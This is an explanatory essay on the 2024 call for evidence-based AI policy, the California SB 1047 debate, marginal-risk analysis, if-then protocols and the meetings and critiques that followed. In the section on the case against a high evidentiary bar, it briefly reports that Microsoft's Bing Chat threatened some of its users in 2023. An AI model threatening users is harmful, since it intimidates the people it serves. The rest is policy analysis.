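# Berkeley RDI's meetings on evidence-based AI policy

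## The September 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy

Evidence-based policy is policy that governments choose, and later revise, using systematic evidence about a problem and what reduces it. On September 24, 2024, seventeen researchers from ten institutions, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, asked governments to make AI policy this way. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* argued that scientists still understood the risks of AI poorly, set five priorities for closing that gap, and called for a series of meetings where people with opposed views could work out policy together.

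Song also co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) with Christine Parlour, a finance specialist. In slides for Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI* (2025), the center reports 18 faculty members and gives its mission as advancing "the science and technology of decentralization", meaning systems that run without a single operator, such as blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Song's research links this subject to AI policy. It spans AI safety, computer security and decentralization, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Dawn Song*. Security researchers begin by asking who might attack a system and how, a question that applies to AI models as well as ledgers. Song had also helped to write the two papers that contain the statement's central ideas. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and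 colleagues, 2024) set out a way to assess the risk that AI adds to the world, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules that take effect only when AI reaches a given capability. The 2024 statement gives Song's affiliation as UC Berkeley and does not mention RDI, so the center's connection to the call is through Song.

### The dispute over SB 1047

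The signatories took their example of a divided field from California, where Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to Maria Bustamante, the Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9.

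The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, redacted where necessary. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill defined critical harm narrowly, as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; conduct on the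 same scale by a lightly supervised model that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or other harm of comparable gravity.

Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

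Much of the argument concerned which risks deserved a law. In *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) complained that the bill left out bias and deepfakes. She signed the statement seven weeks later. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) recounts a similar complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of the harms on Lofgren's list.

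People also disagreed about timing. Anthropic, an AI developer that the bill would have covered, expected the potential for serious misuse "in as little as 1-3 years" and gave the amended bill measured support. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support any legal requirements.

On responsibility, Li argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of a model and should not answer for other people's misuse. Google, Meta and OpenAI likewise wanted the law to regulate harmful uses, not the development process. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio answered Li directly in the commentary *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), writing that no one lets drug or aircraft makers "grade their own homework". He added that open models strengthen the case for early duties, because a developer who has published a model's weights (the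 numbers that determine its behavior) can never take them back.

Part of this dispute was over what the bill said, rather than over evidence. Li warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open models, but the final bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models that a developer still controlled. A closer reading of the bill could not settle the separate question of when catastrophic misuse might become possible.

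### The signatories and the veto

The statement groups its signatories under ten institutions, with Stanford supplying more than a third of them.

| Institution | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Stanford University | Rishi Bommasani, Daniel E. Ho, Dan Jurafsky, Sanmi Koyejo, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song, Ion Stoica |
| Princeton University | Sanjeev Arora, Arvind Narayanan |
| University of Washington | Yejin Choi |
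| Harvard University | Hima Lakkaraju |
| Institute for Advanced Study | Alondra Nelson |
| Cornell University | Emma Pierson |
| McGill University | Joelle Pineau |
| INRIA (France) | Gaël Varoquaux |
| Brown University | Suresh Venkatasubramanian |

They took no position on SB 1047, though some had done so elsewhere. Li had published an argument against it, and Stoica is the first of 228 signatories on an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. The statement lists Pineau under McGill, but a paper by Kapoor and colleagues seven months earlier had listed an affiliation with Meta for Pineau, and Meta opposed the bill. Song, however, had also written on extreme risks with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who all supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for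 effective regulation.

The statement's central demand is that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The signatories define neither phrase. They add that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. A reader in Sacramento that week could easily have taken this as a comment on SB 1047. The signatories' general principle covers knowledge of risks and of "how to successfully mitigate them", but the high standard applies only to evidence about risks, so a measure against a well-documented harm could pass with little proof that it works. The standard drew objections, including in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article with twenty authors, put more weight on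 policy that helps to generate evidence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, five days after the statement's date. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be as dangerous, and would burden large ones even in their most basic uses. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but wrote that any such law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

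No documented link connects the statement with the veto. Newsom's wording resembles the statement's, but he does not mention the statement, and the same language was in use elsewhere. Stoica's co-signatories, for example, had also asked for regulation "grounded in evidence". In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li as one of three experts who would help design the state's next approach. This was the origin of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

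### Marginal risk

The signatories recommended, above all, gathering evidence by analyzing marginal risk, which is the risk that an AI model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who attempt some fraud with a search engine succeed, and that 5 in 100 succeed with a chatbot. Subtracting the baseline of 2 gives a marginal risk of 3 in 100. A study that tested only the chatbot would overstate what the technology had changed. If the figure were 2 in both groups, the fraud would still be a problem, but restricting the chatbot would not reduce it.

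Seven of the seventeen signatories, including Song and Bommasani, had worked on the paper in which Kapoor and colleagues developed the method for open models, those whose weights anyone can download. The method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defenses already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could counter it, and states the remaining assumptions. A model that repeats biological facts available on Wikipedia adds little risk by this measure. Open models added much more risk in the case of sexualized images of real people, because they had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm. The researchers applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six incomplete.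 They cautioned that the studies' failure to establish added risk did not show that there was none.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be used to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers, and they set aside scenarios of AI takeover. The 2024 statement nevertheless recommends assessing marginal risk for a list that ends with "extreme risks". The baseline is easy to find for fraud or phishing, but there is no earlier tool to compare with a system that escapes human control, so the whole risk counts as marginal and the comparison does not help estimate it.

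SB 1047 also included a marginal-risk test. Its definition of "critical harm" excluded any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. The bill's drafters and its academic critics thus partly agreed on how to think about added risk, but they differed over how much of it someone had to demonstrate before a developer came under legal duties.

### The five priorities

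The signatories first called for a better understanding of risk. They asked for publicly supported research on discrimination, scams, misinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, cybersecurity, environmental damage, biosecurity and extreme risks. The list is deliberately broad, covering both the harms that Li and Lofgren found missing from SB 1047 and those Wiener had written it to prevent.

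The signatories went further toward regulation on transparency than their language about high standards might suggest. They discussed requiring developers of advanced models to disclose a model's size, its capabilities, a summary of its training data and methods, and incidents such as the theft of its weights. They also suggested that a registry of capable models might help. They left open who should see which information and which models a rule should cover. The American executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds based on computing power, and the signatories saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers". SB 1047 took its threshold from the executive order, so the criticism applied to it too.

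The third priority is early warning. In the laboratory, evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities by red teaming, which means acting as an attacker. After release, a reporting system would collect cases in which people had misused AI and record the consequences. Someone would also have to decide who receives the warnings. The signatories wanted these detection systems built "as soon as possible" because they thought that much more powerful and risky models were likely "in the near future". That forecast is slightly at odds with their caution about legislation.

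For defense, they asked for new ways of building AI that offer stronger assurances of safety than present methods, and for "immune systems in society". Their example was better security for ordinary computer systems, so that an attacker with an AI model finds less to exploit. This work would be useful whichever forecast of AI progress turned out to be right.

Their final priority was to reduce division among researchers. They described two extremes, strong regulation against extreme risks and no regulation at all, and offered evidence-based policy as a third approach. Song (2024) developed the point a month later in the talk *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, which described a "sudden proliferation of AI bills", about 120 in Congress and about 600 in the states, and warned that "ad-hoc regulation leads to a lot of issues". Song listed a "lost opportunity to avert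 disastrous outcomes" among those issues, which is a safety argument for better law rather than less of it. On transparency, Song said that voluntary disclosure was "not sufficient" and asked for regulation to standardize it.

The counts are of the right order of magnitude. The law firm MBHB's *Mapping the Rise in State-Level AI Regulation in the US* (2024) counted almost 500 state bills by September 9, up from around 130 in all of 2023. But Song's remark that there had been almost no AI bills two years earlier is too strong for Congress. According to an article for Tech Policy Press, dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI were already pending there by early 2023, some from the previous Congress. Most of the federal proposals would never become law, according to an analysis on Government Technology's site.

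### A blueprint of conditional responses

To break the deadlock, the signatories proposed a blueprint that would match conditions to policy responses. A condition might be a capability that evaluators measure in a model or a harm that has demonstrably occurred. In a conditional response, also called an if-then protocol, policymakers agree on an action in advance and take it when the condition arises.

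Arithmetic shows why people with opposed forecasts might accept this. Suppose a safety requirement costs society *c* and prevents harm worth *b* if a certain dangerous capability arrives. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive with probability *p* will want the requirement today only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* is ten times *c*, a person who puts the probability at 50 percent will favor the requirement and a person who puts it at 2 percent will oppose it. If the requirement instead takes effect only when tests detect the capability, society bears the cost only if the capability arrives. The probability then no longer affects the decision, and the two people need to agree only that *b* is greater than *c*.

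Bengio and colleagues had made the same case in *Science* four months before the statement. They wanted requirements that tighten automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows, because such rules are politically feasible "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They were more worried than the statement's signatories that a rule that waits for a positive test result may never take effect, since tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". They therefore proposed leaving large safety margins and making developers of frontier models show that risks stay within acceptable limits. The 2024 statement does not place this burden of proof on developers.

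Conditional rules have another weakness when they take effect only after harm has happened. Responding after the first wave of cases may be soon enough for scams, but it would be too late for a biological attack. A useful blueprint would have to tie that risk to some earlier sign, so the argument again depends on what a laboratory test can establish. People may also disagree about *b* and *c*, since a company may see a shutdown order as ruinous when a safety researcher sees its cost as small.

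The statement gives no example of a capability paired with a response. Its signatories left that pairing to the meetings, for which they set four milestones, starting with a taxonomy of risks and ending with the blueprint itself.

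## Which meetings took place and what they produced

The signatories wanted their meetings, which they called "convenings", to be a lasting forum for people from many disciplines and institutions. Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones: a taxonomy of the ways AI might cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of policy interventions, and finally the blueprint. The two taxonomies were meant to keep anyone from overlooking an important risk or an attractive remedy. The plan had no host, date, budget or deadline.

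There is no known public record of RDI and Stanford holding a workshop to carry out this plan, but they may have held one in private. The signatories had asked for debate "in a trusted setting", which could well mean a closed meeting, and Bommasani had experience with those. In *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), an interview by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Bommasani recalls facilitating a private workshop on open models with the White House and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The public results of that effort included a paper by 26 authors and an influence on the agency's final report. A private meeting on the 2024 proposal might have had similar results, so published work is worth checking as well as event programs.

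### Discussions at other organizations' events

The proposal had an early public discussion a month after its release, at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop in Santa Cruz on October 24 and 25, 2024. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, hosted 160 people from universities, companies, governments and nonprofits, according to its *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Song sat on the five-member program committee and gave a lightning talk on the second day. The slot was too short to cover the proposal in full, so Song went through the five priorities without most of the detail and invited the audience to a 45-minute discussion group that afternoon. Bommasani and Yejin Choi, another signatory, also attended the workshop. FAR.AI's account does not cover the discussion group, so its participants and any conclusions are unknown.

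The workshop was a good place to test the idea. One evening included a fireside chat on what had gone wrong with SB 1047, and a governance session covered policy in Washington, Britain, the European Union and China. David Duvenaud spoke about tying capability evaluations to danger thresholds, half of what the blueprint would need. Some of the proposal's future critics also took part. Stephen Casper gave a talk on outside evaluations as a guide for policy, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell served on the program committee with Song. The following year they and David Krueger published *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The convenings were meant to bring such people together, but it is unclear whether they debated the proposal in Santa Cruz.

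Three days later, on October 28, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where Bommasani worked, held an online workshop with MIT, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The subject was third-party evaluation, the testing of AI systems by people independent of the developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes panels with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, as well as security companies and legal specialists. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind explained that researchers who find a flaw in an AI model have no settled procedure for reporting it, and may not know whether to tell the developer or the many companies using the model. Many speakers agreed on the need for legal protection for outside testers, more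 standardized evaluations and a shared vocabulary.

This event's format came closest to the forum the signatories had described. It brought together people from academia, industry, civil society and government, and it produced points of agreement and a public recording. But RDI was not an organizer, Stanford HAI's account does not connect the event to the 2024 statement, and the panels covered only one kind of policy intervention.

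Song presented the proposal again on December 2, in the course lecture *Towards Building Safe & Trustworthy AI Agents*. That month, Song and Bommasani also had a session at the AI conference NeurIPS, in a workshop on making machine learning easier to regulate. NeurIPS listed the session as *Interactive Discussion on A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy*, but the abstract under that title instead describes an approach to AI governance based on "rights and transparency" and does not mention marginal risk, convenings or a blueprint. The abstract may belong to another talk. No summary of the session has been found.

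*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) later cited this workshop as an example of events where policy researchers meet "to discuss recent research" without forming a consensus. Song was also due to outline the proposal at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, but a talk at another organizer's event is even further than the workshop from the sustained dialogue that the signatories had in mind.

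### RDI's events and other Berkeley meetings

RDI's 2025 summit on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, drew more than 2,000 people in person and 40,000 online, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*, and the center held another in August 2026. Governance came up there among many other subjects.

From August 4 to 6, 2025, RDI also hosted the Science of Blockchain Conference, a large event at Berkeley that it organized with Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research and the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts. RDI's slides list cryptography, distributed systems and economic risk among the topics. RDI held its own summit on decentralization and AI the day before the conference, but neither event was a meeting on evidence-based AI policy.

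Berkeley RDI's *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* announced a one-day workshop for November 6, 2025, with talks to examine AI-enabled attacks and defenses, forecast new risks and find opportunities for collaboration. The announcement lists RDI as the only host. A half-hour panel followed each of the three sessions.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Lessons from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defense research agency's contest for AI that finds and fixes software flaws | Taesoo Kim (Georgia Tech), Riccardo Schirone and Dan Guido (Trail of Bits), Tyler Nighswander (Theori) |
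| Frontier AI labs | Newton Cheng (Anthropic), Ian Brelinsky (OpenAI), Joshua Saxe (Meta) |
| Academia, security companies and government | Dawn Song (UC Berkeley), Nick Landers (Dreadnode), Richard Danzig (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) |

Danzig, the government speaker, was a former Secretary of the Navy, so the program had no serving official. It also had no legal scholars, social scientists or civil society groups, all of whom would have belonged in a forum on the 2024 model. The workshop probably went ahead as planned, since the security company Trail of Bits lists Guido and Schirone's *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) among its past conference talks. RDI announced a second part for November 12, but no program for it has turned up, nor has a report or set of recommendations from either day. The workshop was an expert meeting on one risk and was useful for the second milestone,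 but its stated aims did not include policy.

On April 30, 2026, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing and the technology policy initiative of CITRIS, a University of California research institute, held an afternoon workshop on translating AI research into law. RDI did not organize it, but of the Berkeley events it was the closest in purpose to the 2024 call. According to Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop*, the organizers wanted "evidence-based and adaptive" regulation and a more unified research community. The two keynote speakers were State Senator Jerry McNerney and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had signed the 2024 statement.

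### Progress on the four milestones

The signatories published a good deal on AI policy after September 2024, but much of it came from other projects. For example, Bommasani was a lead writer and Song a senior advisor on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the working group Newsom had requested. Progress toward a milestone is therefore not evidence that a meeting took place.

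The International AI Safety Report, published early in 2025, is a good substitute for the first milestone, a taxonomy of risks. It is a survey of the evidence by an international team of 96 experts led by Bengio, and seven of the statement's seventeen signatories are among its authors, including Song and Bommasani. Song took the list of AI risks for a talk that February, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security* (Song, 2025), from the report. But governments had commissioned the report at Britain's AI summit in 2023, almost a year before the statement, so it did not result from the signatories' plan.

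The clearest progress on marginal risk, the second milestone, is in cybersecurity. Song told the Santa Cruz audience that a study was under way, and in February asked for comments on a draft and answers to a survey. In April, Song and colleagues published *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which reviews hundreds of articles and assesses what AI adds at each stage of an attack and of the defense against it. Because AI's contribution changes with each generation of models, they also set up an observatory, an open platform for tracking AI's abilities in this field. Song presented it that November in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025).

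Cybersecurity is one of nine risks on the statement's list, and no comparable program of work on the other eight is known. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers measure it against inconsistent baselines, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose that 2 in 100 attempts at some crime succeed with a search engine, and that three successive AI models raise the figure to 4, 6 and 8. Each model adds only 2 compared with its predecessor, but the third adds 6 compared with the search engine. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could truthfully report a small marginal risk every time, even though the success rate had quadrupled.

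The effort does not appear to have produced a taxonomy of interventions, which was the third milestone. The October workshop on third-party evaluation examined one intervention in detail, and the *Science* article by Bommasani and colleagues recommends policies that would generate evidence. But the taxonomy was meant to ensure that no attractive option was overlooked, which a selection of favored policies cannot do.

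The blueprint has not appeared either. In the 2025 NeurIPS paper, Bommasani still treats if-then protocols as a new method that a conference might promote. A footnote does give a sample entry, which the 2024 statement lacked. If a developer's AI agents score highly on CyBench, a test of hacking skill, the law could require the developer to put cybersecurity safeguards in place. The entry does not define a high score, which is hard to do because scores can depend on how many tries the tester allows. Song reported that on CyberGym, a similar test from her group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 28 percent of known software flaws with one try at each and about 67 percent with thirty. A legal trigger set at 50 percent would apply to that model if the tester allowed thirty tries, but not if the tester allowed one.

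### Who should convene

In an October 2025 paper, Bommasani considers who should bring the experts together, a question the statement had left open. Thousands of researchers produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report synthesizes it, but Bommasani sees no "bona fide mechanism" for reaching scientific consensus on what that evidence means for policy. This judgment came a year after the call for convenings, which suggests that the convenings had not become such a mechanism. The paper does not mention them. Bommasani describes the *Science* article and similar papers as progress among small coalitions of experts, but no substitute for a large-scale process.

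The case for NeurIPS is that scientific consensus must be both legitimate and credible to policymakers. Legitimacy requires that the participants be scientists and that other scientists can easily join, and more than 16,000 people attended the 2024 conference in person. Policymakers are also more likely to trust a prestigious conference. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political for this work, pointing out that Vice President Kamala Harris went to the first in 2023 to discuss the full range of AI's risks, while Vice President J.D. Vance told the 2025 summit that the subject was opportunity rather than safety. The Safety Report already takes more than a hundred people many months. Bommasani set aside the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI because its function was unclear and American opposition might endanger it. The panel is now a more serious alternative to NeurIPS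 than it was then, since it was still active a year later, when its co-chair, Bengio, addressed the Security Council (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

The proposed model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement by discussion rather than by vote and report remaining disagreements in standardized terms. NeurIPS would begin with low-cost pilots: a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views. Bommasani suggests starting with the questions of which tests of AI models deserve trust and what thresholds should decide whom a law covers. Agreement on these would supply the conditions for a blueprint.

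A faithful copy of the IPCC would not produce the fourth milestone, a document that recommends what governments should do, because the IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Bommasani also acknowledges a criticism of the climate panel, that its search for consensus favors numerical estimates of expected outcomes and can play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which SB 1047 addressed, so the process might help least with the question that had divided the field.

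Bommasani answers researchers who think the field is too divided to try by noting that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people with opposed views of AI can still agree on how to measure it. The paper's example is marginal risk, which experts accept as a standard even though they disagree about how large it is. The example is weaker than it seems, because developers who accept the standard still apply it with different baselines.

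A second difficulty is independence, because NeurIPS relies heavily on money from the AI industry and company researchers help to run it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this problem. RDI would need such rules too, because by August 2026 Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) was listing Song as both the center's co-director and a vice president of AI research at Meta. Using NeurIPS would also change who takes part. The 2024 statement called for legal scholars, social scientists, policymakers and industry representatives to work alongside AI researchers, and a conference that draws its legitimacy from scientists would give these groups a smaller role.

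Bommasani also warns that several bodies seeking consensus at once could worsen the fragmentation they are trying to reduce. If that is right, RDI would do better to contribute expert findings on particular risks to a shared process, as its cybersecurity work could, than to start a competing forum.

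## How much evidence a policy should need

A finished blueprint would have stated how much evidence justifies each response to each risk. Without one, the signatories rely on a general argument for holding highly committal policy to a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues reason that policy should reflect a scientific understanding of AI's risks. They call that understanding "quite limited" and warn that major laws passed without it may backfire, so they want research to come first.

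### The 2024 argument

Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise, but the signatories do not say what counts as understanding. Engineers can know that a bridge design is dangerous before any bridge falls. If lawmakers accept only past harm as evidence, they cannot pass a law against a catastrophe until after it happens. A commentary on the statement, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, raised this problem and noted that people hope never to see such evidence. The signatories partly avoid the problem because their blueprint would also accept laboratory measurements of dangerous capabilities.

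Researchers understand some AI risks better than others. In 2024 nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon, but researchers had already documented harm from AI-made sexual images of real people. Limited understanding of AI risks in general is no reason to delay a law against a harm that researchers understand well.

The warning about premature legislation is the weakest step in the argument. A law based on poor understanding may do more harm than good, but so may having no law, and the signatories do not compare the two. A rule is worth adopting when the probability of the danger exceeds *c*/*b*, the rule's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. A reporting rule that costs 1 and averts a harm of 1,000 needs a probability of only 0.1 percent, while a ban that costs 500 and averts the same harm needs 50 percent. The evidence required therefore rises with the cost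 of the policy, as the phrase "highly committal" implies, but it also falls as the potential harm grows, which the signatories do not mention.

Which policies must meet the high standard depends on what "highly committal" means. The natural reading is expensive or hard to reverse, and the rest of the statement fits it. The signatories favor transparency requirements and suggest a registry of capable models even though they think understanding is limited, so they presumably do not regard those measures as highly committal. On this reading, SB 1047's duties to publish a safety protocol and report incidents would have needed only modest evidence, while its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have had to meet the high standard. But the signatories never specify which policies count, so an opponent of any rule could call it highly committal.

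Putting research first also takes time. The Transformer commentary pointed out that lawmakers may be too late if they wait for a model to show a dangerous capability and then need another 24 months to legislate. It supported requiring companies to write and keep their own if-then commitments, as SB 1047 would have done, but argued that governments should not yet fix particular triggers in law because they knew too little about which capabilities to look for.

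### The case against a high bar

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. One of their examples is Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from them.

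Other gaps in the evidence would remain even if companies shared everything. Subtle bias in a chatbot's associations is harder to measure than explicit prejudice in its answers, and there is no record of failures that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Researchers also choose what to study, and the technology industry employs or funds many of them. A lawmaker who counts the available studies will therefore underestimate some risks for reasons unrelated to their size. The evidence can also overstate risks, since a company may gain from exaggerating how powerful its model is, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

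The three critics also compare recent calls for evidence with the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation. They ask readers to guess the sources of three unattributed quotations, which come from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the letter from Lofgren and other representatives against SB 1047. The resemblance alone does not make Lofgren wrong. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harms that researchers had already documented, while in 2024 nobody had documented mass casualties from AI. The history is more useful as a warning that people can keep demanding more evidence forever unless they say how much would be enough. The signatories had left that question to the blueprint.

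The critics also object that the statement did not disclose five of the seventeen signatories' ties to for-profit companies (Li, Liang, Pineau, Stoica and Varoquaux). The companies included Meta and Databricks, and future AI regulation might affect any of them. Since October 2024 the statement has carried a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but the note names none. The undisclosed ties matter because readers have to rely partly on the signatories' judgment about how much evidence is enough, though the ties do not refute the statement's argument.

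### Regulation that produces evidence

The critics' alternative depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a mandatory nutrition label is a process rule. The critics accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt the label sooner, since the label supplies missing information.

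Suppose a technology has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and restricting it would cost 10 but prevent harm of 100 if it is. Doing nothing carries an expected harm of 5, so a government with no better information should not restrict it. Now add a disclosure rule that costs 1 and reveals whether the technology is dangerous in time to restrict it. The expected cost is then 1.5, because the rule always costs 1 but the restriction, which costs 10, is needed only if the danger is real. The rule is worthwhile because nobody knows beforehand whether the technology is dangerous. Its advantage shrinks if the disclosures are unreliable or come too late.

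The paper lists fifteen goals for regulation of this kind. Developers would register frontier models with the government, assess their risks, and have an independent party do the same. They would report on how people use the models after release, describe their security measures and any shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. Regulators would see all the documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. By the critics' count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States met one, by having an AI safety institute.

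The critics answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They also say that light rules would lead to heavy ones, as some fear, only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

The burden of documentation may be greater than the critics acknowledge, because a court can use the documents against a company. They themselves quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting known dangers in writing. Developers required to write something could respond with vague language, so the independent assessments matter a great deal to the scheme.

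The signatories had already asked for much of what is on the list, including a registry, model testing and incident reporting. The critics acknowledge this in a footnote but complain that the statement gives regulators no particular role in these measures. So the two groups disagree less about which information to collect than about whether the law should require companies to provide it.

### The revised position of 2025

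All seventeen signatories wrote about the subject again in the July 2025 *Science* article, with Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer as additional authors. The article lists RDI among Song's affiliations and discloses outside interests, including Li, Liang and Stoica's ties to companies.

The *Science* article acknowledges the abuses the critics had described. It says that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to delay policy, and that fossil fuel companies misled the public while their internal reports predicted severe harm. It cites the critics' paper in this passage, and the critics had thanked Song and Bommasani for discussions, so the two groups knew each other's arguments. The article does not attribute any change of position to the criticism. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the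 article, Bommasani said the aim was for policy to help produce evidence faster and so avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

The *Science* paper discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, and one that waits may leave society vulnerable. To address this, the paper proposes policy that produces evidence, and it makes six recommendations.

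The authors want governments to encourage both developers and trusted outsiders to test models before release. Many companies already test their models, but according to press reports cited in the paper, pressure to release quickly has cut the time available. The authors also want developers and testers to publish the conditions of each test, such as who paid for it and whether the testers could disclose unfavorable results, because a reassuring result means little without this information.

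They go further on information sharing and ask governments to require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Most of the 14 companies in a 2024 transparency index scored poorly on explaining how they reduce risk. These disclosures should reach the public as well as officials, since journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms.

Tests before release cannot show how a model affects society once many people use it, so the authors recommend monitoring harms afterward. A database of incidents would help, but someone must first define an incident and decide who has to report it. The authors also recommend legal protection for independent researchers acting in good faith. Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily people could misuse it. Doing so breaks the company's terms of service and can lead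 to account bans or lawsuits.

Their case for stronger defenses elsewhere in society does not depend on proof that AI adds risk. More secure software stops hackers whether or not they use AI, and controls on the sellers of biological materials could stop an attacker no matter where the instructions came from. Finally, they ask governments to help scientists establish where they agree. Nobody knows how much experts agree, even about what would count as credible evidence that AI helps people develop biological weapons.

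| | 2024 statement | 2025 *Science* article |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of evidence | "High evidentiary standard" for highly committal policy | Evidence should be "credible" and "actionable"; neither 2024 phrase appears |
| Acting on limited evidence | Significant legislation may do more harm than good | Policymakers "should not remain idle" |
| Transparency | Requirements would help, but their scope needs study | Governments should require more disclosure |
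| Matching evidence to responses | The blueprint, the last of four milestones | A subject for future work |

The new position answers much of the objection about delay, but it is less ambitious than the old one about what should happen once the evidence is available. The authors mention if-then protocols only briefly, near the end. They observe that health policy relies on trials and observation while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts, but they do not choose a standard for AI. A government could follow all six recommendations and learn a great deal, but still have no rule for deciding when to restrict a model.

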